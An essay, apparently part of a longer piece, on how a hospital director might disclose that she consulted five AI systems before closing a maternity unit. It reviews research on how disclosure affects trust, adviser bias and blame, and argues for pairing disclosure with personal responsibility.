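> I have decided to close the maternity unit on 1 June because we cannot staff it safely at night, while the larger hospital can safely staff its own. Some women will have a fifty-minute drive, and I judged that risk acceptable. Before deciding, I asked five AI systems (System A 4.1, System B 7, System C 2.5, System D 3 and System E 5.2), "Should the maternity unit close?" Each read my summary of our staffing, costs and births, which did not include ambulance times. On 2 March four systems recommended closure, and System D advised waiting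 until we had more ambulances. On 4 March I shortened the summary and asked again, and all five recommended closure. I made no other runs. Both summaries and all ten answers are on our website. On 1 March I told the board's secretary in writing that I was leaning towards closure. The answers made me more confident and persuaded me not to wait for the autumn recruitment round. I would probably have waited if most of the systems had advised it. I could have rejected the advice, and I answer for the decision, my choice of systems and what I told them. I will take questions at the town hall on 20 March.

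The disclosure is unflattering because readers can see that the objection about ambulances disappeared after the director shortened the summary, and can ask her why. "Five independent systems agreed" would have been true of the run on 4 March, but it would have hidden both the objection and the change to the summary.

Solozobov points out that many organisations keep enough data to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether it was a good one. An outsider who had the question, the summaries and the version numbers could put the same material to the same systems, if the companies still offered those versions. But the systems would probably produce the same recommendations. The outsider can learn what was wrong with those recommendations from the sentence about the missing ambulance times.

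Even a reliable panel will often have some dissent, though readers may take it as a sign that the panel failed. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61 percent of questions. A narrow split is still a good reason to be less confident. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time overall, but only about 85 percent of the time when the vote is 8–6. The director should therefore publish the actual count, since "mixed" or "broadly in agreement" could describe either a few dissents or a narrow split.

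### What disclosing AI use does to trust

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust fell even when people disclosed that a human had reviewed the AI's work, and even among participants who often used AI themselves.

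Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. That gives people a reason to disclose, but only if they expect to be caught. Suppose public trust in the director would fall by 15 points if she disclosed the panel and by 30 if she were exposed. If she cared only about trust, she would do better to hide the panel whenever she thought the chance of exposure was below one half.

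In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), the same researchers examined why people lost trust. They first asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who had begun using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate. Some called it unusual or lazy, and one wrote that "moral legitimacy requires clarity about accountability".

In the experiment that followed, 94 people read a dismissal letter from the managing director of a warehouse company. Those who learned that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave an average trust rating of 2.38, compared with 2.81 for those who were told nothing about AI, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. They also considered the managing director less committed and less authentic, with less typical working methods. Schilke and Reimann suggest that organisations could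 reduce the loss of trust by making AI use seem normal, showing effort and demonstrating "human ownership", but they did not test these remedies. They also warn that an unenforced disclosure rule would penalise those who obey it.

Other research suggests that the content of the disclosure matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) studied how much detail news articles give about their use of AI. It found that not every disclosure reduces trust, and describes a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news. *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) tested AI-generated news images on 1,171 people. The images reduced trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, whatever explanation came with them. But people reacted more favourably if the stated reason was to protect victims' privacy than if it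 was to save money or if there was only a plain disclaimer. The director might likewise lose less trust by saying that she consulted five systems to look for objections than by saying that they were cheaper than consultants.

None of these studies involved a panel, and all of them measured trust or acceptance rather than blame for harm. Disclosure can also lower trust for good reason. If a professor's AI system grades badly, students should trust the grades less once they know about it. Similarly, the model disclosure should make people doubt that the director weighed the ambulance problem properly, because she may not have.

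### Can disclosure make people behave worse?

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest. According to Cain's dissertation of the same title, the experiment divided 147 students into estimators and advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, then estimated its value. They earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers could examine the jars closely, and each sent an estimator a suggested value.

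The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimators were accurate suggested an average of $16.48. Advisers who earned more when the estimators guessed high suggested $20.16 if the estimators did not know about this incentive, and $24.16 if a prominent note disclosed it. To measure how far these advisers exaggerated, Cain compared their suggestions with the honest estimates they had also written down. The suggestions were $3.32 higher without disclosure and more than $7 higher with it.

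Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect their audience to discount the advice, or because they feel morally free to exaggerate once the audience has been warned. The audience may not discount the advice enough to make up for this. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Their estimates moved towards the suggested figure, and warning them that it came from someone trying to push their estimates up or down made no significant difference.

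Later work leaves open how general the problem is. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both explanations further and again found that disclosure could lead to more biased advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that laboratory results are mixed, and that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients, but a district with one hospital lacks that competition.

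The coin-jar advisers were anonymous students who profited from misleading a stranger and never had to explain themselves. The director differs in all these ways, and she makes the decision herself. She is most like an adviser when she reports to her board. Having admitted that she was leaning towards closure, she might feel free to give the board a one-sided summary, and board members might not allow for this enough.

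### Claiming the blame or passing it on

In the last paragraph of the model disclosure, the director accepts that the decision was hers, which she could not do just by listing systems and versions. The best evidence on whether accepting responsibility helps comes from politics. Miller and Reeves gave Americans accounts of invented and real crises in which an elected executive accepted responsibility, blamed others or did neither. They ran the experiments on a nationally representative panel and on paid online volunteers, and measured approval of the executive, willingness to vote for them and opinions of their leadership.

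Executives who accepted the blame kept more support than those who deflected it, whatever the severity of the crisis or the respondent's party. Deflecting blame either didn't change people's opinion of the executive or lowered it. If the same is true of hospital directors, "five systems agreed" could be worse than no excuse. However, no AI was involved, and people might react differently to an official who blames software rather than another official.

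The result also gives insincere officials a reason to claim responsibility. Someone who says "the buck stops here" and then refuses to answer questions may gain the same approval, at least until people notice. The town hall meeting in the model disclosure therefore matters more than the sentence in which the director accepts responsibility, because it gives people a chance to hold her to it.

### When disclosure is the excuse

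A sceptic might object that publishing the panel's role is itself a way to launder responsibility. A director who releases ten AI answers, two summaries and a page of version numbers has told everyone how much the AIs were involved, and journalists will probably write about the AIs. If a patient is later injured, the director can deflect blame by replying that she was completely open about the process.

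The objection is strong against disclosures that describe little besides the panel. "This decision was informed by AI" warns the public but gives them nothing they could use to challenge the decision. Full disclosure is harder to abuse because it includes the systems' dissent, the earlier run and the director's first view, which all count against the story that five independent advisers made the choice for her. She could still bury these in an appendix, so the model disclosure starts with her decision and her reasons, which would still make sense if someone deleted every sentence about AI. If no reasons remain once those sentences are deleted, the director either has handed the decision to the panel or is concealing why she made it.

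Secrecy would stop her from advertising the panel, but it would also stop anyone from discovering the missing ambulance times, and the law sometimes requires an explanation anyway.

No experiment appears to have compared disclosure alone with disclosure plus a statement that a person takes responsibility for the decision. The nearest evidence is Schilke and Reimann's finding that trust still fell when people learned that a human had reviewed the AI's work. But saying that someone reviewed a decision is a much weaker claim than saying they made it. "A manager checked the output" still implies that the AI system made the decision, and could easily make the manager a moral crumple zone.

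A direct test would need four versions of the director's announcement: one in which she only discloses the panel's role, one in which she only takes responsibility for the decision, one in which she does both and one in which she does neither. It could show whether taking responsibility reduces the loss of trust that disclosure causes, or raises trust by the same amount whether or not she discloses the panel. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effects of taking responsibility with and without disclosure, the test would need about 784 people per version. The researchers should also ask participants who made the decision and whom they would question about it. If a disclosure lets nearly everyone answer correctly, it may serve the public better than a more reassuring one that leaves people confused, even if it lowers trust.

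Until someone runs that test, the case for combining disclosure with ownership rests mainly on what each lets the injured patient's family do. Disclosing the panel lets them find the gap in the summary, but unless the director also takes ownership, nobody has accepted a duty to explain it. If she takes ownership without mentioning the panel, the family can question her but may not know to ask about the summary. A director with time for only one sentence should still choose "I closed the unit, and I will answer your questions", because the family can then ask how she reached the decision.
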